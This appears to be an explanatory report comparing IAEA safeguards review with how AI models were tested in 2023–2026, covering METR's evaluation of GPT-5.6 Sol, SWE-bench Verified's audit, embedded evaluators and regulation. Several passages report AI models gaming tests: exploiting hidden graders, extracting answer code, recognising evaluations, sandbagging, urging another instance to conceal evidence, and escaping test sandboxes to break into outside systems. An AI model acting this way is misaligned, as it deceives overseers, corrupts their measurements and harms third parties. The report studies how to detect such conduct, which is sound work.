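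Inspectors can also sample what the tool sets aside. If the tool had missed two real events and an inspector checked a random 69 of the 689 items it set aside, the chance of finding at least one would be about 19 percent. One such check would be poor protection against a particular diversion, but by repeating it over many reviews, inspectors could learn whether misses were common. Each check would take a little over an hour.

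### When the machine's label is wrong

The Joint Research Centre says that inspectors keep "full control over the outcomes" of the review. They decide what each of the 11 events means, but unless they also check the other 689, they rely on the tool to rule out anything there that needs their attention. Motion detection already worked this way, but it left inspectors with many more pictures and so more chances to notice something odd by accident.

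Labels can also affect how people look at the pictures they do see. Gastelum, Matzen, Divis and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories studied this in visual search experiments, including searches for cooling towers. In these experiments, a simulated model's marks were sometimes wrong. They found that some types of error harmed people's performance more than others, and that the size of the effect depended on the model's overall accuracy.

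NGSR's prefilled reports carry a related risk. An inspector who has to write down every activity must look for each one, while an inspector who receives a list may check only the items on it. If there were five cask movements and the list has four, nothing on the list shows that one is missing. The IAEA could measure this effect by giving inspectors lists with deliberate omissions and counting how many they notice. The results would also show whether experienced inspectors do better than new ones.

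### What the IAEA says AI may not do

In 2021 Sokolov reported that AI could become a "smart aid" to safeguards inspectors but would not replace them. His group had also studied using AI to verify spent fuel from radiation measurements and images of its blue glow. The AI was sometimes as accurate as traditional instruments, but the group did not consider it accurate enough to make decisions on its own.

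The IAEA returned to the subject at a workshop in Vienna in January 2025, with 30 outside experts. The workshop report, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, credits AI with gains in reviewing surveillance footage and sorting open-source information, but states that AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". It also calls for human control of safeguards processes and the resulting findings and conclusions.

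The Department edited this report, but according to a disclaimer, the participants are responsible for the views in it. The report is therefore good evidence of the IAEA's thinking, but not a formal rule. The Department said it would use the results in its internal policies and guidelines on AI.

The word "cannot" could mean that AI is not good enough or that the IAEA should not allow it. Some of the reasons workshop participants gave concern ability. They said that AI does not separate correlation from causation, and that language models will inevitably produce some false but plausible answers. These reasons may weaken as models improve, and the report describes AI as progressing from tool to consultant, collaborator, expert and autonomous agent.

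The reasons about responsibility would remain. The IAEA's conclusions have legal and political consequences for a State, and staff who recommend a conclusion have to explain it to a departmental committee. If an inspector asks an operator about a cask, both can look at the picture, but an operator shown only a network's score of 0.93 would have nothing specific to respond to.

The limit applies only to conclusions, however. It does not specify how much footage software may clear without anyone looking at it, and the IAEA is already delegating work of this kind.

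In the year to June 2025 the Department also introduced a chatbot built on an offline large language model, mainly for administrative support, and began using AI to process paper copies of declared information. These uses carry less risk, since staff can check a typed figure against the original page. For surveillance, the workshop suggested exploring models that combine images and language to detect unexpected movements. An inspector might ask such a model to find any object leaving through a particular hatch, which could help catch an unfamiliar container that a cask detector would miss. The workshop also saw a role for AI agents in repetitive tasks, with strong protections against unauthorized access, manipulated data and unintended behavior.

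### The case for delegating more

The argument for delegating more to software concerns the routine work that comes before deciding whether a State is honest. Nobody at these workshops proposed letting software make that decision. The participants in 2020 wanted pilot projects that would free inspectors from the more mundane parts of surveillance review. Marco Steinberg, a strategic design expert who gave the opening talk, warned that institutions overestimate the risk of changing and underestimate the risk of not changing.

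The clearest reason to use machine learning in surveillance review is that it could save inspectors time. Carrie Mathews, an IAEA official quoted in Wagman and Nicula-Golovei's *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology*, said that technology lets inspectors focus on inspections instead of compiling reports or doing other repetitive tasks. Inspectors found the changed pipes at Fordow in 2023 by visiting the plant, which supports her point. If the IAEA spent the saved hours on such visits, it could miss slightly more in surveillance review and still detect more overall. It would not get this benefit if it used the hours to cope with a tight budget.

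Inspectors make mistakes too, so a fair test would compare the network with a tired inspector. Thomas and colleagues point out that review demands intense focus over large amounts of data. Evans (2024), in *Safeguards applications*, describes some field inspection tasks as tedious and error-prone. For these tasks, Sandia has a prototype digital assistant, Inspecta, that can help verify seals. If, hypothetically, inspectors missed 5 percent of cask movements in a long static record and a network missed 1 percent, requiring a person to view everything would make safeguards worse. Neither the IAEA's 2025 report nor the Joint Research Centre's announcement gives a miss rate for the tools or for inspectors, though this comparison would do the most to settle the argument.

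Even a network with a lower average miss rate than human inspectors might not be good enough, because its mistakes are more predictable. One inspector may miss a cask late on a Friday and another may not, so an operator cannot plan around their mistakes. A network tends to make the same mistake every time it is given the same scene. An operator who discovered that it failed to detect casks under a tarpaulin could hide casks that way repeatedly, perhaps at several plants. The IAEA would have to keep the network's weaknesses as secret as its cameras' trigger thresholds and change the model from time to time.

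The IAEA could reasonably delegate more review to software on routes where a radiation detector covers the same movements as the camera. If the software missed 5 percent of movements and the detector missed 2 percent, both would miss one in a thousand, provided that the failures were independent. The detector would register spent fuel even under a tarpaulin, although heavy shielding could reduce its signal. At a store with only a camera, the IAEA would have more reason to keep an inspector checking a sample of what the software had cleared, because there would be no second record.

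## How AI models are tested, 2023–2026, and where people still decide

AI developers already let software do much of the reviewing that the IAEA still gives to inspectors. People may read only a small share of the transcripts from a model evaluation, but they still choose what to test, write the scoring rules and decide what a score means.

Since GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI has let independent teams examine early versions of its models before release. One of those teams became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. Governments have also set up testing bodies, including what are now the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

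The usual division of labor looks like this:

| Step | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the harm to test for | Almost nothing | Pick the harm and the ability that would make it possible |
| Build the tasks | Collects problems and checks that they run | Write or select tasks and define a correct solution |
| Run the model | Starts every attempt and keeps the transcript | Choose the tools, the instructions and the number of attempts |
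| Score the attempts | Runs hidden tests or asks another model to grade | Design the tests and settle disputed scores |
| Read the transcripts | Searches for suspicious passages | Read a selection and define cheating |
| Compare with a threshold | Supplies the scores | Decide whether the model has crossed it |
| Publish | Almost nothing | Write, redact and approve the report |

### From a possible harm to a set of tasks

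METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched as its flagship in July 2026, went through all of these steps. The test concerned the risk that a model could do AI research by itself, so that AI systems might improve faster than people could check them. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, treats this as one of its main categories and sets two thresholds for it, High and Critical.

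Automated AI research is hard to test for directly, so METR uses software tasks as a stand-in. It estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, then looks for the model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, more of the shorter tasks and fewer of the longer ones.

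OpenAI gave METR access to the final model and to a version without the usual safety restrictions. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working toward an answer. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire and supplied a guide to its harness, the software that lets a model use tools such as a command line and returns the results to it.

Software can handle the next stage with little human help. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, publishes a free framework called Inspect. A tester supplies the tasks, a procedure for working with the model and a scorer. The scorer can compare an answer with a known one or use another model to grade it, and Inspect logs the whole exchange.

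If a tester ran 200 tasks six times each and a person needed half an hour per transcript, reading all 1,200 would take 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. Testers therefore use software to find the transcripts worth reading, and if a grader accepts a wrong solution, the mistake can go unnoticed.

### What counts as cheating: GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) found that Sol often raised its score without doing the task as intended. In one case, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected such behavior more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness, but noted that the instructions and task wording can also affect the rate.

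METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy the task does not allow, to get a better score. Under its standard rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. The estimate was 71 hours when METR discarded those attempts and above 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

The reason for such a wide spread lies in how the horizon is calculated. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

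P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, or the task length at which that chance is 50 percent, and k sets how fast the chance falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times. It solves the task without cheating four times, passes by cheating five times and fails once. If k is 1, the formula becomes h = 16 × p/(1 − p), where p is the success rate. The table compares this invented case with METR's estimates for Sol.

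| Rule for cheating attempts | Successes in the example | Horizon in the example | METR's estimate for Sol | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 4 of 10 | 11 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 4 of 5 | 64 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 9 of 10 | 144 hours | over 270 hours | not given |

The example is simpler than METR's method, which fits many tasks at once, and it was easy to choose numbers that gave a close result. But it shows that once a model passes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on the few attempts it fails, so reclassifying a handful of them moves the horizon by days. METR's largest estimate is about 24 times its smallest, for the same model and transcripts.

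There is a reasonable case for each rule. A company that wants finished software would count cheating as failure, because a program that only fools the tests is useless to it. Someone worried about a hostile model might count it as success, because breaking into a hidden test file is also a skill, although it may be much easier than the task itself. Discarding the attempts can make a model look better than it is if the model cheats mostly on tasks it cannot solve honestly, although the rule seems neutral. In Sol's case, discarding also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval runs up to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

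The standard rule also depends on reviewers catching the cheating. If they missed one of the five cheating attempts in the example, they would count five successes instead of four, and the horizon would rise from 11 hours to 16.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged the risk from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold. This seems a sensible reading, but people reached it by weighing partial evidence, and the other benchmark scores came from OpenAI, the company whose model was being tested.

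### The threshold

OpenAI itself made the formal decision on risk levels. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it treated Sol and its two smaller sister models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, which meant extra safeguards. It decided that none of the three reached High in AI self-improvement.

The framework describes High self-improvement roughly as an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A time horizon in hours does not settle whether a model has reached that level. Someone has to decide whether completing half of all 11-hour software tasks is enough, and two informed people could disagree.

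METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes such a disagreement with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data, so the disagreement did not arise simply because METR knew less.

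METR also measured how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the investigation took 11 weeks and that benchmark scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Staff using the most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The benchmark trend is better evidence, because the staff estimate came from informal polls and interviews and people can misjudge their own productivity.

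Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

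### People checking a grader: SWE-bench Verified

An automated grader can be wrong for years without anyone noticing. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was the standard measure of how well models write software. Each problem came from a real fault already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model got the unfixed code and a description of the fault, and had to write a fix that passed every test without seeing the tests.

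In 2024, OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 problems from an earlier version of the set, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were causing the slowdown.

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4 percent).

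In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One problem was to write a tool that reads type hints (notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds), but the tests failed any solution without a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a fix for three faults, so models that followed the description exactly still failed. The other seven had various faults.

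If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems honestly, the highest honest score was 418 out of 500, or 83.6 percent. The best reported score was already close to that. Some points may have come from memory, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's chain of thought showed that it knew about the parameter from the project's release notes.

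OpenAI used GPT-5 as an evaluation agent to look for more of this. GPT-5 questioned three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach to their answers. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the models revealed. A second judge model checked that GPT-5's questions had not given away the answer, and people then reviewed the strongest examples that OpenAI published. Every frontier model tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems.

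The audit was also much less likely to find tests that were too lenient than tests that were too strict, because it started from problems that o3, a strong model, kept failing. A lenient test can pass a broken solution, and the audit did not sample the problems that o3 reliably passed.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to the news site NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found problems that broke about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. The engineers who reviewed the first benchmark in 2024 were careful, and three of them checked every problem. But they judged each test before strong models had tried it, and a bad test is easier to find once a capable model has failed it 60 times.

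### Models that recognize a test

Even a perfect grader can give misleading results if the model behaves differently when it is being tested, and models can often tell when they are. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models which of about 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

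Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, gives a different kind of rate. In about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model wrote that it might be in a test. That is probably a minimum for how often it suspected a test, since a model can do so without mentioning it. Newer models have since replaced both models. METR published no rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment.

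The effect on a measured rate could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of real situations, recognizes a share r of tests and always behaves well in the ones it recognizes. Testers would then observe misbehavior at the rate

m × (1 − r)

If m is 2 percent and r is 80 percent, testers would see 0.4 percent, and a developer might think the problem was a fifth of its actual size. Recognition can also make behavior worse, because a model that detects a hidden grader can search for it, as Sol did.

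METR therefore found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because they could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence. METR wrote that testers could not determine whether a model had learned to avoid detection through a traditional evaluation before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

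*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reaches a similar conclusion. It lists evaluation awareness as one of three limits on testing only the finished model. Some of the worst risks may also arise while a company is using a model internally before release, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. For example, in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research points out that testing a final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

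### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The developer sees its test results first and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether to release it. Outside evaluators have mostly worked on terms the developer agreed to. METR tested Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information, and it warned them not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight".

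Earlier in the year, METR had tried a broader format, assessing the risk from AI agents in use inside four companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information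 or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarizes all four arrangements.

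| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with employee-like access; no approval needed to publish |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
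| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks on site |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; also publishes findings |

Reinforcement learning, in the fifth row, is training by reward for successful results.

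Critics of the OpenAI program say it falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

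Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it another way. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was off for two weeks in August. Apollo can report this if the logs show the same gap. Otherwise, OpenAI has to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers would not learn that the monitor was off.

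Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that people should be glad OpenAI chose credible assessors when nobody forced it to, but should also make clear that it has not met Altman's commitment. This seems right. Apollo Research should learn far more in four months inside the company than it could from a few weeks with a finished model.

Anthropic will directly fund the work of another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. The developers also choose their assessors, so a company that disliked a report could pick a different one next time.

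### What governments can do with the results

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments, including internal controls on models, a team to check that the controls work and outside audits. On December 3 the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by January 31, 2027, though neither deadline is legally binding.

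CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, and the UK AI Security Institute can test models that developers give them, but neither has legal power to stop a release. They can also test some models without the developer's cooperation. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI did not have to ask DeepSeek for access because anyone can download its models.

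Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require a developer to hand over documents, including its test results. If these are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk on the scale of the whole EU market, it can demand access to the model, including its source code, and either evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

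Developers that refuse face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the limit would be 600 million euros. The Court of Justice of the EU can review a fine, so a company could contest how the Commission's experts read a transcript.

In the United States, the strongest legal pressure so far has come after something went wrong. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation. Courts and investigators can compel a company to produce test records, but usually long after the model has gone into use.

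## Which IAEA checkpoints would carry over to automated AI testing

Courts and regulators take up AI incidents one at a time, but since 2023 researchers, company leaders and officials have proposed a permanent international body for AI modeled on the IAEA. Critics have mostly answered that AI is too unlike uranium. Some IAEA checkpoints depend on uranium much more than others, but both sides tend to argue about the institution as a whole.

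### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asked whether states that signed a treaty on AI could check each other's compliance. He compared the verification systems for nonproliferation treaties, US-Russian arms limits, and nuclear test bans. The strongest system of each kind had no known major failures, but weaker ones did. For example, IAEA safeguards without an additional protocol repeatedly missed secret plants. He concluded that verifying an AI treaty could be about as hard as problems that nuclear arms control had managed, if governments prepared for it. They would need ways to inspect AI chips without exposing the secrets on them, and a limited verification system that they could expand when the political will arose, as they expanded safeguards after Iraq.

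Baker's argument works because inspectors can count, locate and examine chips, much as they do fuel assemblies. A chip could also keep a tamper-evident log of its activity, which would help show how a company had trained a large model but not what the model could do. One of Baker's sample rules would stop training once a model's cyberattack skills reached a certain level, "as measured by some objective benchmark". The history of SWE-bench Verified suggests that such a benchmark would be hard to agree on and harder to keep accurate.

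Baker did the research mainly as a contractor with OpenAI's policy research team. In May 2023, a month after his report, OpenAI proposed an agency like the IAEA, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea in June. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) found no political appetite for anything so elaborate and noted that the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in late 2024, did not mention such an agency.

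In October 2026 Sam Altman described three possible futures to OpenAI's staff and reportedly favored the one with an IAEA-like body, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, which cites The Information. The body would audit models before release and verify the work of all leading laboratories. He also reportedly told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind its competitors.

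Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, and Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, rejected the comparison within weeks of OpenAI's proposal. The most damaging objection for a testing body is that AI capabilities, unlike nuclear material, cannot be weighed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that they have no equivalent of accountable nuclear material. A proposal that does not solve this would copy "the institutional form without its epistemic foundation", creating an agency with inspectors and a board but no material to account for.

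Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn add in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that people can copy and modify AI models indefinitely because they are software, whereas a bomb needs scarce material that governments can withhold. They also note that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while the value of AI rises by degrees. A testing body would therefore have no natural equivalent of the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA treats as significant. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told the news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI counterpart of the IAEA was unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control.

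Private companies also hold most of the systems that inspectors would want to test. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, summarizing a Foreign Affairs analysis, notes that governments designed and built nuclear weapons under strict control, while the leading AI companies have strong commercial motives and move faster than public institutions.

Supporters answer that the IAEA also started small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It found that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it helps to know why a successful nuclear measure would not work for AI.

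In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) rates how feasible an AI version of each of 24 of the IAEA's verification tools would be, leaving aside whether the world needs a new agency. The same tool-by-tool approach works for the steps where a person or body has to make a decision.

| Checkpoint in safeguards | Counterpart in AI testing | Does it exist? | Verdict |
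|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization of equipment and software | Approval of graders, evaluation agents and test environments before their results count | Testers check their own tools | Needs changing |
| Authentication of data | Signed transcripts and a fingerprint of the tested model | Logs exist, but outside signatures do not seem to be standard | Carries over |
| Review of flagged events | People read the transcripts that software selects | Yes | Needs changing |
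| Questions and visits | Written questions, interviews and embedded evaluators | At a few companies | Carries over |
| State evaluation group | A standing team that assesses one developer | In an early form | Carries over |
| Committee and peer review | Reviewers who did not do the testing | In part | Needs changing |
| Director General's conclusion | A named outsider's yearly conclusion | No | Carries over for statements about the past |
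| Board's finding | An international body that can find a breach | No | Fails for now |

### 1. Authorizing the tools

The IAEA can authorize a camera once and rely on it for years, because a fuel cask looks much the same in 2026 as it did in 2012. AI tests stop being useful sooner, as happened with SWE-bench Verified despite its careful review in 2024.

Authorization would therefore have to expire. Testers could keep a set of transcripts that people have already judged, including honest solutions, broken ones and known kinds of cheating. The grader would have to sort these transcripts correctly again before the results for a new model counted. The transcripts would have to stay secret, since a model trained on them could learn what the grader looks for.

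Evaluation agents need a different kind of approval than cameras do because they choose their actions as they run. When GPT-5 questioned other models for OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, it adapted to their answers, so nobody could have approved its questions in advance. An authorizing body could still approve an agent's tools, network access and run length.

The test environment also needs checking. According to Tom's Guide, some Claude models reached the internet during cybersecurity tests that should have been cut off from it, and then broke into other organizations' real systems. The IAEA runs an unattended system for 90 days before installing it. A much shorter trial, in which a technician tried every route out of the test environment, might have found the open connection.

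This checkpoint could probably keep up with new AI models if a formal body authorized a set of old transcripts and a pass mark, then let testers run the check themselves, because a grader can work through the transcripts overnight. The best argument against the checkpoint is delay, which is a good reason not to copy the IAEA's procedure. The IAEA took well over a decade to replace its cameras, while AI companies replace models within months, so a formal authority might end up approving graders for models that nobody uses anymore. Even the faster check would miss kinds of cheating that nobody had thought to include. Krawec also notes that formal standards for verifying AI development do not exist yet, so someone would have to write them first.

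### 2. Authenticating the data

The IAEA's cameras sign each picture with a key that the plant operator does not hold. In an AI test, the harness would sign the transcript with the outside tester's key as the test ran. It would also record a hash of the tested model, which is a short code computed from the model's file. If anyone changed even one of the model's billions of numbers, the hash would almost certainly be different.

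Models are easy to copy exactly, and an exact copy has the same fingerprint as the original, so a tester could check a year later whether a company was still using the model that passed. A different fingerprint would work like a broken seal, showing that something had changed but not what or how much. Companies update their models often, so mismatches would be common, and each update would need at least a short retest.

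The weakness is that the developer usually runs the computers, so it could answer the tester's questions with one model and present the fingerprint of another, much as an operator might hold a photograph in front of a camera. The IAEA deals with this by owning the camera and sealing it. Without that control, even a signed picture would prove little. An AI tester would need its own hardware, people inside the company, or chips that keep the kind of log Baker describes, which still need research.

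The outside tester also has to protect its own keys. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A stolen signing key would be more serious, because the thief could forge transcripts.

### 3. Reviewing what the software flags

When an inspector finds a cask in a flagged picture, they can determine whether the operator declared a transfer that morning. Most AI tests have no such declaration, because the developer does not know in advance what its model will do.

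Suppose a model has to make a slow program faster, and the transcript shows it opening a folder that contains the expected answers. If the instructions put the folder off limits, the model cheated. If they do not mention it, the reviewer has to decide whether a reasonable programmer would have thought the task allowed opening it. Two careful reviewers could disagree, and that could change the published result.

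The IAEA has one process that resembles this. Its Open Source Information System collects news, scientific articles and social media posts twice a day, and Krawec reports that AI ranks the items by predicted relevance to safeguards. Analysts then confirm or discard the items by hand and correct wrong labels, which takes them five minutes to an hour a day. They have no declaration of what normal news looks like, so they rely on their knowledge of the countries they cover. This is good enough because the IAEA uses the items to supplement its own measurements, but in an AI test the transcript is often the main evidence.

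Testers could make up for part of the missing declaration by writing one themselves. Before a run, they would list the tools, folders and network addresses that the model may use, and software would flag any action outside the list. A connection to an unlisted address would then be an anomaly, whatever the model's reasons for making it. But listing forbidden folders in the model's instructions also tells it where the answers are, so testers would have to hide some limits from it. The software would also miss sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a dangerous task, because the model uses only permitted tools.

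The developer could submit a declaration too, such as a prediction that its model will solve 40 to 50 percent of a set of tasks, before seeing the outside tester's results. The IAEA already requires operators at some facilities to submit their declarations before it releases its data to them. A score of 70 percent or 15 percent would then need an explanation. The developer might have guessed badly, but a low score could also point to sandbagging.

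Repeat runs give testers another kind of baseline. If a model misbehaves in 5 percent of its attempts at a task, six attempts have only about a 26 percent chance of showing it, while 60 have about a 95 percent chance. Repetition alone can miss something the model does every time, because it will look normal. Testers can address this by changing one condition. If the model passes 70 of 100 runs when it can open the answer folder and 40 of 100 when it cannot, access to the folder raised its pass rate by about 30 points, give or take 13. Testers can learn this without reading a transcript. IAEA inspectors have no comparable method, since a nuclear plant cannot repeat a past day's operations with one condition changed.

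The remaining option is for people to read in full a random sample of the transcripts that the software did not flag. This is slow, but it can reveal behavior that nobody thought to write a rule for. Reviewers also learn what ordinary runs look like, much as inspectors learn from regular visits what is normal at a particular plant. If two people read each transcript separately, their disagreements will show which rules are unclear.

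Automated testing would still need this human checkpoint, even if software is better at applying a definition of cheating. Software can read every transcript without getting tired, and without a declaration to check against, a person's opinion may be no better than the software's. But someone has to choose the definition, and METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 11 hours to more than 270, show how much can depend on that choice. Testers also need transcripts that people have read to find out how often the software is wrong.

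According to Baker, no State has attempted to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, so the IAEA has no real cases on which to measure how well its review would catch a diversion attempt. AI models cheat often enough to give testers plenty of cases. With these changes, human review could become easier to evaluate in AI testing than it has ever been in safeguards.

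### 4. Questions and visits

A State has to clarify its reports when the IAEA asks, and inspectors can check on site. AI evaluators have started to question developers and inspect their systems in similar ways. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft of Anthropic's internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. For an earlier review of a pilot risk report, METR also interviewed key employees. Its team inside Anthropic can now follow up a strange transcript by looking at the systems that produced it.

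Evaluators can also question the model, but they should treat its answer as a lead rather than as evidence, because a model that has tried to hide something in a test may give a false explanation of it.

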